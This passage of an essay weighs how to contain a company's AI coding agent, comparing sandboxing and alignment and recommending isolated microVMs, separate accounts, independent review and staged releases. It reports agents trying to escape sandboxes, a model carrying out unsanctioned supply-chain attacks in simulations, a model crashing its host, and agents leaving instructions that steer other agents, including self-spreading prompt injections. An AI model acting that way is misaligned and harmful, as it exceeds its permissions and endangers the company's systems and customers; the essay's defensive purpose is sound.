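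Those who blame alignment ask why the agents were trying to get out at all. A boundary that fails once in 10,000 attempts is adequate if agents rarely test it, but not if thousands of them test it all day. The UK's AISI has investigated the models' behaviour as well as its own controls. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack during its own tests. If agents become both more capable and more prone to such attacks, stronger boundaries may only keep the risk from growing.

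Better alignment would reduce how often agents try to cross a boundary, but it cannot replace the boundary. A well-behaved agent can misread a request, as in the deleted-database incidents, and its user can unknowingly pass on an attacker's instructions. georgebuilds treats sandboxing and alignment as separate problems because a sandbox takes effect only after the agent has made a bad decision.

Green raises a harder problem with groups of agents. In a passage Willison quotes, he says that the instructions OpenAI's agents left for one another in the package service changed what the recipients did. Personal agents that share email, chat or documents could influence one another in the same way. Green compares this to a worm, a program that spreads by itself between machines. OpenAI's researchers have found that models will pass on self-copying prompt injections, though Green knew of no case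 outside the laboratory. This can happen without any sandbox failing, because the message travels through a service that each agent has permission to use.

Others object more to a common type of sandbox than to sandboxing itself. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) says "It won't work" about relying on an off-the-shelf virtual machine, and quotes Trail of Bits in support. But Trail of Bits recommends using a better sandbox.

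The infrastructure camp is right about what a company should do, even if it is wrong to dismiss the models' behaviour. A company that buys access to a model cannot retrain it and has little means of checking its alignment, but it can decide which workloads the agent runs beside. Sandboxing is enough when the worst outcome of an escape is tolerable, which depends mostly on what is outside the sandbox. An escape beside a sensitive workload is intolerable, and no single sandbox now available is reliable enough to be the only protection there.

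### Three placements for the company's agent

The engineer could keep the agent on the company server and isolate it with a separate account, an operating-system sandbox or a container. Any of these would be much safer than running it under her own account. But the agent would still share a kernel with the customer database and the build system, so one kernel flaw or careless file permission would expose them to the agent. The agent also reads bug reports from strangers, and the company should assume that its model can find flaws. The company should refuse this placement, however much monitoring or human approval it adds, because the most serious harm would be permanent and a leak could be complete before anyone responded.

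**In a separate virtual machine on the same server.** This is a closer decision. A small, well-maintained microVM with no live credentials, no access to internal services and a filtered network would stop almost all accidents and most attacks. GPT 5.6-Cyber did not escape from Firecracker, the virtual machine monitor that the engineer would probably choose. But it did crash the host, and a crash on the company server would stop customers from placing orders. The agent and the customer records would also share one host kernel and one group of administrators.

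The company should therefore also refuse this placement as a permanent arrangement. It might accept it for a few weeks while it prepares something better, if the agent reads only material written by staff and the host receives security updates within hours. The problem is the sensitive workloads on the same host, so the same microVM would be a good choice on a machine whose other contents the company could accept losing.

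The agent can run in a separate account and network from the sensitive workload, using a microVM on different hardware and a cloud account that holds nothing else. The production system rejects the agent's credentials, and no network route connects the two. The agent works on a copy of the code with made-up customer data and installs packages from an approved mirror that production does not use. Any credentials it can access should belong to non-production accounts with strict spending limits, as Willison recommends for coding agents. An escape from the microVM would then expose an account that the company can delete and rebuild.

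The company should accept this placement on two conditions, one of which concerns real orders. When the agent works with invented data, it reads untrusted bug reports and can communicate externally, but it has no private data, so it avoids the trifecta and satisfies the Rule of Two. If a bug appears only with a particular customer's order, using that order gives the agent private data. The engineer can have the lookup tool remove the name and address first. If the bug depends on those details, she should use a new session that has no access to the original bug report, where she can describe the problem in her own words. That session's only outgoing connection should be to the model's provider, through a proxy that accepts only the company's own account.

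The other condition concerns the code, which still travels from the agent to the build system and then to customers' computers. Willison's objection to the Rule of Two applies here, because an agent with no private data can still make a harmful change. If one reviewer is the only safeguard, a single failure again lets the agent harm people who cannot undo the damage. The company should require a reviewer who did not assign the task, and run each build in an environment that the agent cannot alter. It should also release changes to its own staff some days before customers receive them. The delay gives staff time to notice what the reviewer missed, though a carefully hidden change could still get through.
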